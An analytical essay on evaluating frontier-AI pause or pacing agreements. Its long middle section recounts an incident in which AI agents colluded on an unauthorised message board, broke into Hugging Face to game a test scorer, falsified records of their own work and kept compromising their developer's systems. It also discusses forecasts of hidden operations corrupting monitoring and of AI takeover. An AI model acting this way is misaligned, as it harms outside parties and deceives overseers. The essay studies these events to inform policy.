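# Judging a Pause or Pacing Agreement on Frontier AI by a Catastrophe That Does Not Happen

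## What a pause or pacing agreement is, and why its main benefit cannot be seen

A pause or pacing agreement is a commitment among artificial intelligence (AI) companies, or a rule that governments impose on them, to slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Its purpose is to give researchers time to learn to control such systems before one becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, which here means mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. Supporters have proposed such agreements since 2023. By December 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies backed some form of slowdown, and two American legislators had drafted a law to require it. The governments of the United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks of AI but had announced no limit on the pace of its development.

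### Pause, pacing and ban

A developer builds an AI model by training a very large network of adjustable numbers on text, computer code and other data until it performs well. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability any developer has reached at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is now far behind the frontier.

Building a model largely consists of writing code and running experiments, and frontier models now do a good part of both. Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build more capable AI models, in the extreme case with no human involvement. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) says that AI does not yet do this alone but already helps humans do it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the Claude developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster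 since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. He fears that this process could outrun alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

A pause is a temporary halt to raising the capabilities of frontier models, while existing models stay in use. Under pacing, capabilities keep rising, but no faster than some limit. Amodei asks for pacing, and says he does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies can still release new models under pacing. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models during the autumn of 2026 while promising to moderate their speed.

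Unlike a pause or a pacing agreement, a ban has no end date. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, combines a ban with a pause. It would permanently forbid superintelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency is running and has set rules for that AI.

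People use the words "pause" and "pacing" loosely. OpenAI "paused" training of its most capable models in September 2026, but frontier development continues when one company stops for a while and its rivals carry on. Amodei rejects a pause today, but his September essay sets out four levels of possible cooperation with China, and *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes the highest level as a full pause. For anyone voting on an agreement, what it stops and for how long matter more than its title.

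### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. The signatories also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop.

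Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra months, since the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing for research, but it is weaker against the signatories' other purpose, which was to gain time for shared safety rules and working regulators. A government can build those before the dangerous models exist.

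Employees of frontier AI companies revived the idea in July 2026 with an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. That month, during a test, a large group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident as his two reasons for changing his mind. He proposed action at three levels: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and coordination with China. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express.

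On 13 September President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Nine days later, at the United Nations, he promised to encourage superintelligence and not to rein it in. He also announced that American government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" sounded fake to him. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concluded from his remarks that he did not know "superintelligence" already had a technical meaning. Several official texts of late 2026 have "super intelligence" in their titles but concern AI in general.

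China's reply was a different kind of refusal. Amodei had asked for a global slowdown and, in the same essay, for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered on 14 September that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The state-run newspaper Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". Neither ruled out a slowdown as such, but both rejected one on terms that would keep China in second place. Anyone drafting an agreement for China to sign would have to deal with that objection first.

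Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their bill on 23 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. Its odds have probably improved a little, because the Democrats won the November elections and take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto bills and stays in office for two more years.

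Meanwhile, the US and Chinese governments have chosen softer measures. In late September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

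In the United States, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that White House officials met the signatories again on 3 December and settled some deadlines: each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These measures provide supervision but don't limit how fast a company can train its next model.

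By then the companies' own proposals had become more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He repeated that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and for proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each new capability threshold. Casar replied to Amodei that evening that only a ban would be enough. In early December Trump still held that nobody can put a brake on AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

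### A benefit that nobody observes

Suppose that Congress passes a pacing law in 2027, China accepts something similar, and nothing terrible has happened by 2032. Amodei could say that the extra time had prevented a catastrophe. Trump could say that the same five years had proved him right. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he complained of "negative forces" predicting things that would not happen. Although the two men disagree about almost everything else in the case, both would have predicted that no catastrophe would occur under such a law.

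The benefit of the agreement is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Only one of the two occurs, so nobody can observe both and measure the difference.

Medical researchers face a version of this difficulty. They never learn whether a vaccine saved a particular patient, but they can give it to ten thousand people, withhold it from ten thousand others and compare the number of cases. A pause or pacing agreement cannot be tested this way, because the catastrophe can happen only once and would reach both countries that signed and countries that did not, so the non-signatories cannot serve as an untreated group.

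Some invented figures give a sense of how little a quiet period can teach. Let the chance of catastrophe over the term of the agreement be 10% without it and 2% with it. The benefit is then a fall of eight percentage points, which would be enormous. Now consider how likely a quiet outcome is on three different suppositions:

| Supposition | Chance that nothing happens |
|---|---|
| The danger is real and the agreement works | 98% |
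| The danger is real and the agreement achieves nothing | 90% |
| There was never any danger | 100% |

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, an observer should multiply the odds between two suppositions by the ratio of these chances. Someone who began with even odds between a working agreement and a useless one would finish at about 52 to 48. If the even odds were instead between a working agreement and no danger at all, they would finish at 49.5 to 50.5, slightly favouring no danger. A more effective agreement is even harder to distinguish from the absence of danger. If it removed the risk entirely, the first and third rows would both read 100%, and an observer could not distinguish them however long the quiet lasted.

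Opponents of a pause learn hardly more from a quiet period without one. Developers ignored the 2023 letter and trained systems far stronger than GPT-4, and no catastrophe followed. On the same invented figures, someone who put the chance that the danger was real at 50% should lower it to about 47%. The evidence from several quiet years doesn't simply add up, because the models change each year. The lack of a catastrophe in 2024 is evidence about that year's models, but the worry is about systems that nobody has built yet.

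It is not obvious what would happen without an agreement, because some companies have already slowed down. OpenAI paused in September at what it called "a real competitive cost", and Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model until January. Companies might do more of this on their own after another bad incident, or they might stop once a rival pulls ahead. An agreement deserves credit only for the delay it adds to what they would have done anyway, and the length of that delay is a guess.

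### The preparedness paradox

Emergency planners call it the preparedness paradox when successful prevention makes a threat look exaggerated, so that people come to see the prevention as a waste. The usual example is the year-2000 computer bug. Programmers spent years repairing software, few serious failures occurred when the date changed, and many people decided the repairs had been unnecessary.

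Warnings about AI can be treated the same way. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If this has not happened by September 2027, it may be because developers tightened their controls after he and others raised the alarm, or because he was wrong. His critics will find the second explanation more natural, because the downsides of caution are easy to point to, such as a model's late launch and the revenue lost. Amodei himself mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and a slowdown might put other families in that position. But the people an agreement saved from a catastrophe would not know that it had saved them.

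None of this is an argument for any particular agreement. Even a worthless agreement will very probably not be followed by a catastrophe, and its creators will be able to call that a success. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, fear something close to this from Amodei's plan. Common Dreams (2026) quotes their warning of "safety-washing", in which companies continue to act dangerously with official approval. Whether or not they are right about the plan, good luck could hide such a failure for years. The absence of a catastrophe can therefore make a bad policy look as successful as a good one, and an assessor who waits for the outcome will have almost nothing to judge by.

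The evidence has to come from somewhere other than the final outcome, and most of it has to be in hand, or at least specified, before the agreement takes effect. For anyone who must draft such a text, vote on it or review it later, the work comes down to these questions, in this order:

1. Which parts of the case for danger can researchers test now, before any catastrophe?
2. What exactly would the agreement restrict, and what would people do with the time?
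3. By how much would that use of the time lower the probability of catastrophe?
4. What would waiting cost, including any dangers that waiting itself creates?
5. How should a government choose when competent people disagree widely about the probabilities?
6. Which results, written down in advance, would count as success, as failure, or as grounds for ending the pause?
7. How have later reviewers judged other disasters that did not happen, and how far can an AI agreement borrow their methods?
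8. Given the answers, is the case for a pause or for pacing good enough to act on?

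## Which parts of the case can be tested before a catastrophe

The case for a pause or pacing agreement consists of several claims, and researchers can test some of them much better than others. In order, they are:

1. AI systems more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe.
2. The safeguards that companies now use would not stop it.
3. The agreement would slow the growth of capabilities.
4. The extra time would produce better safeguards.
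5. Those safeguards would still work on the more capable systems that come later.
6. The agreement would not raise other risks by more than it lowers this one.

"Safeguards" covers everything that keeps a model from doing harm, including its training, monitoring and security.

An agreement lowers the overall danger only if all six claims hold, so modest doubts about each one add up. Someone who considers each claim 90% likely, given the ones before it, should give all six together a probability of 53%. At 80% each, the probability falls to 26%. This is a reason to examine every claim, since debates about a pause tend to cover only whether AI is dangerous. It is not an argument against an agreement, because even a 26% chance of preventing a catastrophe may be worth a great deal.

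### What researchers can check now

Researchers can measure whether AI models have the abilities that a catastrophe would require, though they cannot stage the catastrophe itself. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, point to studies in which AI models designed working virus genomes and outperformed human virologists on questions about complex laboratory procedures. They conclude that the risks of automating AI research are plausible but difficult to evaluate on existing evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, describing AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, which they say requires no drastic policies. Better measurements of ability will not settle the disagreement, because much of it concerns what people do with the abilities, such as whether defenders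 adapt in time and how much companies delegate to systems they cannot supervise.

Amodei's claim that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer is easier to check, and the early evidence was mixed. Fist and Khan noted that Anthropic's own tests seemed to put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, but as of August an index kept by the independent research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a bolder forecast from the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who extended the trend in release dates and got a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. Hammond also suspected that companies would by then keep new models private by default, in which case outsiders could not check his forecast.

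The claim that present safeguards are inadequate is probably the easiest of the six to support before a catastrophe, because a single breach shows that a safeguard can fail, however many tests it has passed. The incidents of 2026 included several breaches.

Auditors can also measure whether capabilities slow down, if companies let them in. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests tracking a combined score such as Epoch's index, with some private tests to make cheating harder. In November OpenAI published figures for its models' perplexity over time and proposed them as a pacing measure, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A company could cheat by training its models to do badly on the chosen tests, though AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this.

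Outsiders without access can see very little. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of its delayed training run or will see the new one. Even auditors with full access have to measure a slowdown against an expected trend, which they need to write down beforehand.

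An experiment described by Fist and Khan gives some early evidence of what researchers could do with the extra time. Anthropic gave its models and two human researchers the same open problem in AI safety and a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. If this result generalises, a few extra months could produce a lot of safety research, because AI would do much of the work. But Anthropic was testing its own product, on a problem where progress could be scored, and nobody has a comparable score for whether a model is hiding its goals. Companies that have already delayed their work could provide a more direct test by publishing which safeguards they added during the delay.

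The other risks an agreement might create depend on how rivals respond. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. These predictions differ on the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Observers can measure that gap within months, but they couldn't measure a secret government programme this way.

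### How little a quiet period proves

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a poor substitute for any of these tests. Suppose that pacing halves a 10% risk. A quiet period then has a 95% chance of following an agreement that works, and a 90% chance of following one that achieves nothing. An observer who began with even odds between the two should afterwards believe that the agreement works with probability

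0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.95 / 1.85 = 51.4%.

It would take 55 such periods in a row, all of them quiet, to bring the observer to 95%.

The absence of a catastrophe is stronger evidence that regulation helped if the danger is larger. AI Futures Project gives an example in which racing ahead has a 75% chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover and strict regulation reduces it to about 40%. The chance of avoiding a takeover would then be 25% if the regulation didn't help and 60% if it did, so the same observer would move from even odds that it helped to 71%. As in the earlier example, though, the absence of a catastrophe would be even more likely in a world without any danger.

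AI Futures Project proposes that governments might require each company to keep its existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, below 1% a month. Confirming from experience that a company meets this limit would take almost 25 years. If the true risk were exactly 1% every month, the chance of *n* months in a row without a catastrophe would be 0.99ⁿ. This chance first falls below 5% at 299 months, so an assessor would need that many months without a catastrophe to reject a 1% monthly risk at 95% confidence.

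| Quiet months observed | Highest monthly risk still consistent with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After a year without a catastrophe, the record would still be compatible with a monthly risk of 22%, which hardly anyone would knowingly accept. Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes the risk stays the same every month while the models keep changing. AI Futures Project wants governments to enforce a limit on this risk through forward-looking assessments instead.

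### Testing for very rare failures

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours and manufacturers were moving more of the controls into software. Two papers published in 1993 examined whether testing could ever confirm that software was that reliable.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails, so testers running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

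Butler and Finelli found, using data from six experimental programs, that a shortcut programmers had hoped for hardly helped. The method was to fix each bug as it appeared, plot how quickly failures became rarer, and extend the line until it reached the required level. Even if the line stayed perfectly straight, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

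AI companies can test for rare failures more easily than aircraft makers can, because they can run tens of thousands of copies of a model at once and many of the failures that worry them are far more common than one in a billion. If a model breaks a given rule once in a thousand attempts, a company can discover this in an afternoon. But the result applies only to that model, in conditions like those of the test.

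### Whether safeguards transfer to stronger models

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that past failures can be used to predict future ones only if the future resembles the past. Engineers could not test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another. They also could not assume that a repair made the program safer, because a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse that fault may be. Running the program for a long time without trouble seemed to be the only way to gain confidence in a repair.

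This kind of prediction requires the next AI model to resemble the last. But a stronger model has different abilities, people give it different tasks, and it may find ways round a safeguard that its predecessor could not have found. Training that removes a bad habit from one model may fail on the next or produce a worse habit. The claim that safeguards will transfer is therefore the hardest of the six to test in advance, and a pause depends heavily on it. Two years spent perfecting safeguards for today's models would be of little use if those safeguards stopped working on the first model trained afterwards.

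Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. By the same reasoning, researchers may not learn much from the models of 2026 about those of 2028. He reasonably answers that today's models, unlike those of 2023, can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study the behaviour they fear. This answer works for dangers that grow gradually, but less well for abilities that no present model has, such as the ability to outwit all of its supervisors at once.

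In his November essay, Amodei says that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems. But he doubts that careful management will be enough for superintelligence, and no test on today's systems can settle that.

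Researchers can still test whether safeguards transfer from one model to the next by taking a safeguard developed on an older model and trying it, unchanged, on a newer one. If a monitoring system built for the models of early 2026 also catches misbehaviour in those of late 2026, that is some evidence that it will catch misbehaviour in the next generation. Several successes in a row would be better evidence, especially if the researchers had predicted them. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Researchers also can't test a safeguard on the newest model until that model exists, and by then it may already be dangerous. The worst known AI incident of 2026, for example, happened during a company's internal tests.

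### What happened at Hugging Face

A precursor is a smaller, observable event that has some of the same causes as the feared catastrophe. Precursors are valuable because they can happen more than once and people survive to study them. The most important so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known weaknesses in software. To see their full ability, it had switched off some of the protections that normally block hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the dangers of advanced AI, later spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026)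 that about 1,200 of the agents had set up an unauthorised message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The test gave the agents part of their motive. Its designers estimated that about 30 to 40% of the software targets could not be exploited in the permitted way. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to deceive the automated scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They already had a way of producing the answers and wanted to make it look as if they had earned them. OpenAI's first account had said only that the models were trying to cheat, and Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find them stealing the answers.

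Wijk and colleagues also report that the agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90% of those active on the board at its height quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsifications the investigators found were small trials, and wherever agents explained why they were interested in altering transcripts, the aim was to fool the scorer, not a human.

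Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the intruder in the July attack reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign of changes to its public models. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

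Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their investigation. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions that matter most for judging a pause: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

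Incidents reported elsewhere provide some evidence of a wider pattern. Fist and Khan note that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, have reported similar but less complex incidents. Senator Sanders, in a letter that thezvi reproduces, told three company heads that Meta had reported one too. He treated the incidents as proof that the companies had reached the point where they had promised to stop.

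### Warning or negligence

Amodei reads the incident as a warning because the agents were already willing to attack strangers' computers for a test score, and their limited abilities kept the damage small. Those abilities are rising quickly, so in his view a later swarm could cause a disaster without having worse motives. He bases his botnet warning on this reasoning and puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

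Cotra goes further, writing that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within six months frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could then corrupt the company's monitoring and recruit later, stronger models. Her 50% is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. Her six-month forecast is more useful because it has a deadline, the end of February 2027. But outsiders may still find it hard to judge, because it concerns what agents could do, and a successful hidden operation would leave little visible evidence.

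Security experts tended to blame OpenAI. Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick (2026) quotes him in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* and argues that the company presented its own carelessness as a sign of its models' power. She thinks this steers legislators towards dramatic remedies such as kill switches, when the appropriate ones are ordinary measures such as compulsory reporting, outside audits of containment and liability for harm to third parties. Researchers cited in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* considered the attack noisy and its techniques old, and said that someone should have stopped it. Newport argues in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that no agent went rogue, because the test was designed for systems that get round restrictions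 and break into servers, and these systems did so.

Later evidence strengthened the charge of negligence. According to The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had received warnings that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. The message boards in training had also continued for about two months before the attack.

Newport's claim has held up less well. The agents had instructions to use one particular weakness and a warning that any other approach would fail. They understood this restriction and worked hard to get round it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that breaking into someone else's servers was clearly not an acceptable way to solve the task. Klonick's article appeared four weeks before Wijk and colleagues published their findings, so she could not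 consider the 700 cooperating agents or the falsified records.

The two readings conflict less than their supporters suggest. Negligence explains how the agents got out, but not why so many of them tried to. Amodei accepts that carelessness can also produce bad motives. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he attributes Anthropic's own incidents partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments. These faulty exercises can reward a model for cheating, and it may learn to cheat as a result.

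The negligence reading weakens one argument for a pause, that the world needs years of new science, because a company can disconnect a test network from the internet in a day. But it strengthens the claim that present safeguards would not stop a catastrophe. A company that fails to secure a dangerous model may well fail to secure a more dangerous one, particularly when it is racing its competitors.

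The readings also lead to different predictions. If the main cause was poor containment, better containment and monitoring should nearly end such incidents. If the main cause was the agents' willingness to break rules, incidents should continue at several companies, in new forms each time. The researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect the latter, saying security controls alone will not prevent similar events as agents improve. Companies could test this before another accident by fixing the containment, repeating the experiment on a disconnected network and checking whether the agents still try to break out.

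### What a precursor can show about a larger event

The Hugging Face incident in July disproved some reassuring assumptions, at least for OpenAI's models. A sceptic can no longer say that separate agents would not find one another, would not make sacrifices for a group, or would refuse to join something they recognised as wrong, because one case is enough to show that agents can do otherwise.

The probability of a catastrophe of this kind depends on how often incidents begin and how often one grows out of control. The July 2026 incident provides evidence mainly about the first, so it cannot show how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose there are four comparable incidents a year. If one in a thousand grows into a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 0.4%. If one in twenty does, it is 19%. Both figures are consistent with the findings about July. The 700 attackers don't narrow the range much, because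 they shared a message board and mostly the same underlying model, which makes them closer to one observation than to 700.

Investigators have to know what caused the small event before they can connect it with the large one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks an investigation should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably remove the cause. The August investigation had to leave most of these questions aside. METR says a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Its answers would be better evidence for judging the case for a pause than many more quiet months.

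Tracking precursors is also a far quicker way to find out whether an agreement works than waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose again that companies have four serious incidents a year, occurring independently, and that a working agreement would reduce this to one. The chance of a year with no more than one incident is then 74% if the agreement works and 9% if it does nothing. After such a year, an observer who began with even odds should be 89% confident that the agreement works, compared with 51.4% after a period without a catastrophe. That would be good evidence that the agreement prevents incidents, but whether it also prevents catastrophes depends on how far the two share a cause.

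The incident count is only as reliable as the reporting. Cotra points out that the July agents made little effort to hide from humans and could easily have tried harder, so later warnings may be less clear. Companies may also prefer not to publish embarrassing failures. If an agreement led them to report less, the number of known incidents would fall and the agreement would appear to be working.

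## What the agreement would restrict and how the time would be used

An agreement can slow frontier AI in several ways, and some would gain far more time than others. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated some of the delays with a forecasting model that his group, AI Futures Project, maintains. The delays below in days, weeks and months are his. The limit of about a year on an American pause comes from the group's earlier proposals for domestic regulation.

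| Instrument | What companies could not do | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Raise frontier capabilities at all | As long as the pause lasts, but about a year at most if only the United States pauses |
| Minimum shares of computing power: 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Spend more than 5% on raising capabilities | Grows while the shares apply, mostly at lower capability levels |
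| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Use a new frontier model to improve later ones during that time | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later; automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5–5 months later |
| Waiting period of 14 days | The same, for 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks later |
| Capability thresholds | Train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without matching safeguards | As long as the safeguards take; none if they are ready |
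| Six-week delay of one training run | Start that run | 2–3 days |

### How the restrictions would work

A pause would be the simplest to enforce. AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, which leaves none for training new ones. Engineers could still find more efficient ways to run the existing models, and companies could stockpile training data to use after the pause. AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap until regulators are ready to let training resume under limits. It estimates that China would catch up about a year after an American halt, so the United States could hardly pause for longer unless China joined. An international pause could last years or decades.

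The agreement would let some research continue by setting minimum shares for how companies use their computing power. Companies would use at least 70% to serve customers. They would use at least another 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, or give it to safety non-profits. That leaves at most 5% for raising capabilities, but safety research also produces findings that make models more capable, so AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that the true share is about 10%. The agreement would also forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Otherwise a customer could do the restricted work and sell the results back to the company.

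Under a waiting period, a company may train a more capable model and sell it immediately, but may not use it to help build the next one. The AI Futures Project earlier proposed a stricter version, in which only models that finished training at least nine months before could assist with AI research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei combines a waiting period with capability thresholds in five principles for an American law, which would apply only to frontier companies. As Diario TI summarises them, they are:

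1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block any release, training or internal use that carries an unacceptable risk.
3. Companies give embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors, roughly the access an employee has. Bank supervisors already work in a similar way.
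4. Companies observe a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen. Safety work is exempt.
5. Regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without equivalent improvements in safety.

Only the fourth and fifth directly limit speed, though a regulator could also limit it by using the blocking power in the second. Amodei would also let individual states set stricter rules and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Thezvi, who criticises much of the essay, strongly agrees with him on both points.

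Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds in the fifth principle. He would leave them to an agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. Until someone sets the thresholds, nobody can estimate how much time they would gain, and copying the principle unchanged into an agreement would give that agency the most important decision. OpenAI's proposal of the same day also relies on thresholds, but Diario TI reports that companies would agree on the standards among themselves, with no specific role for government. AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power used for AI research, because auditors can count it.

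### How far to trust the estimates

Lifland's estimates rest on assumptions that favour the waiting period. He assumes it begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make a string of small improvements and argue that none counted. Each of Lifland's figures is also the median of a wide range of outcomes, and he describes them as highly uncertain.

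A waiting period gains time only if new models speed up research. If they do, work on each generation has to wait for help from the one before it, and the delays add up. Researchers can keep using older models in the meantime, so each wait delays progress by less than its full length. AI Futures Project considers it an advantage that the delay depends on how much AI speeds up research, since people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to slow progress very little.

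The best evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from a METR investigation at Anthropic. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. A waiting period would gain much less time if the true figure is near 1.3 than if it is near 3. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot judge whether the acceleration will last.

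Limits on computing power require a different calculation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures AI ability by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If the horizon would otherwise double every four months, it would instead double every eight, and an ability three doublings away would arrive in two years rather than one.

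However, this model leaves out by assumption the case that worries Amodei most, in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. It also covers slower growth in computing power, whereas the 70% and 25% minimums would impose a single large cut. After the cut, the computing power in the remaining 5% would grow as fast as the company's data centres did.

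Delaying one training run gains only two or three days because the company's staff and existing models keep improving its methods in the meantime. A run that starts in January can therefore use better methods than one that started in November. Lifland thinks the actual gain would be larger than in his model, but only slightly.

### What the extra months are for

Amodei's complaint about the 2023 letter was that nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. In 2026, he says researchers could use it to study current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He believes that even one or two extra years spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

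Yet Lifland estimates that the waiting period Amodei proposes would gain between two and five months. The rest of Amodei's year or two would have to come from capability thresholds that nobody has set, or from an agency that lengthened the waiting period. Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. He expects researchers to need many years to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI helps them, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Since the proposals now under discussion would gain only months without China's participation, anyone planning the work should probably start with what a few months can achieve.

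A slowdown provides calendar time, and it also frees people and computing power from capabilities work. Some safety work goes faster with more staff and chips, so a company could speed it up today without delaying anything. Other safety work takes months no matter how many people do it, and a delay is hardest to replace for that work.

### Alignment and interpretability research

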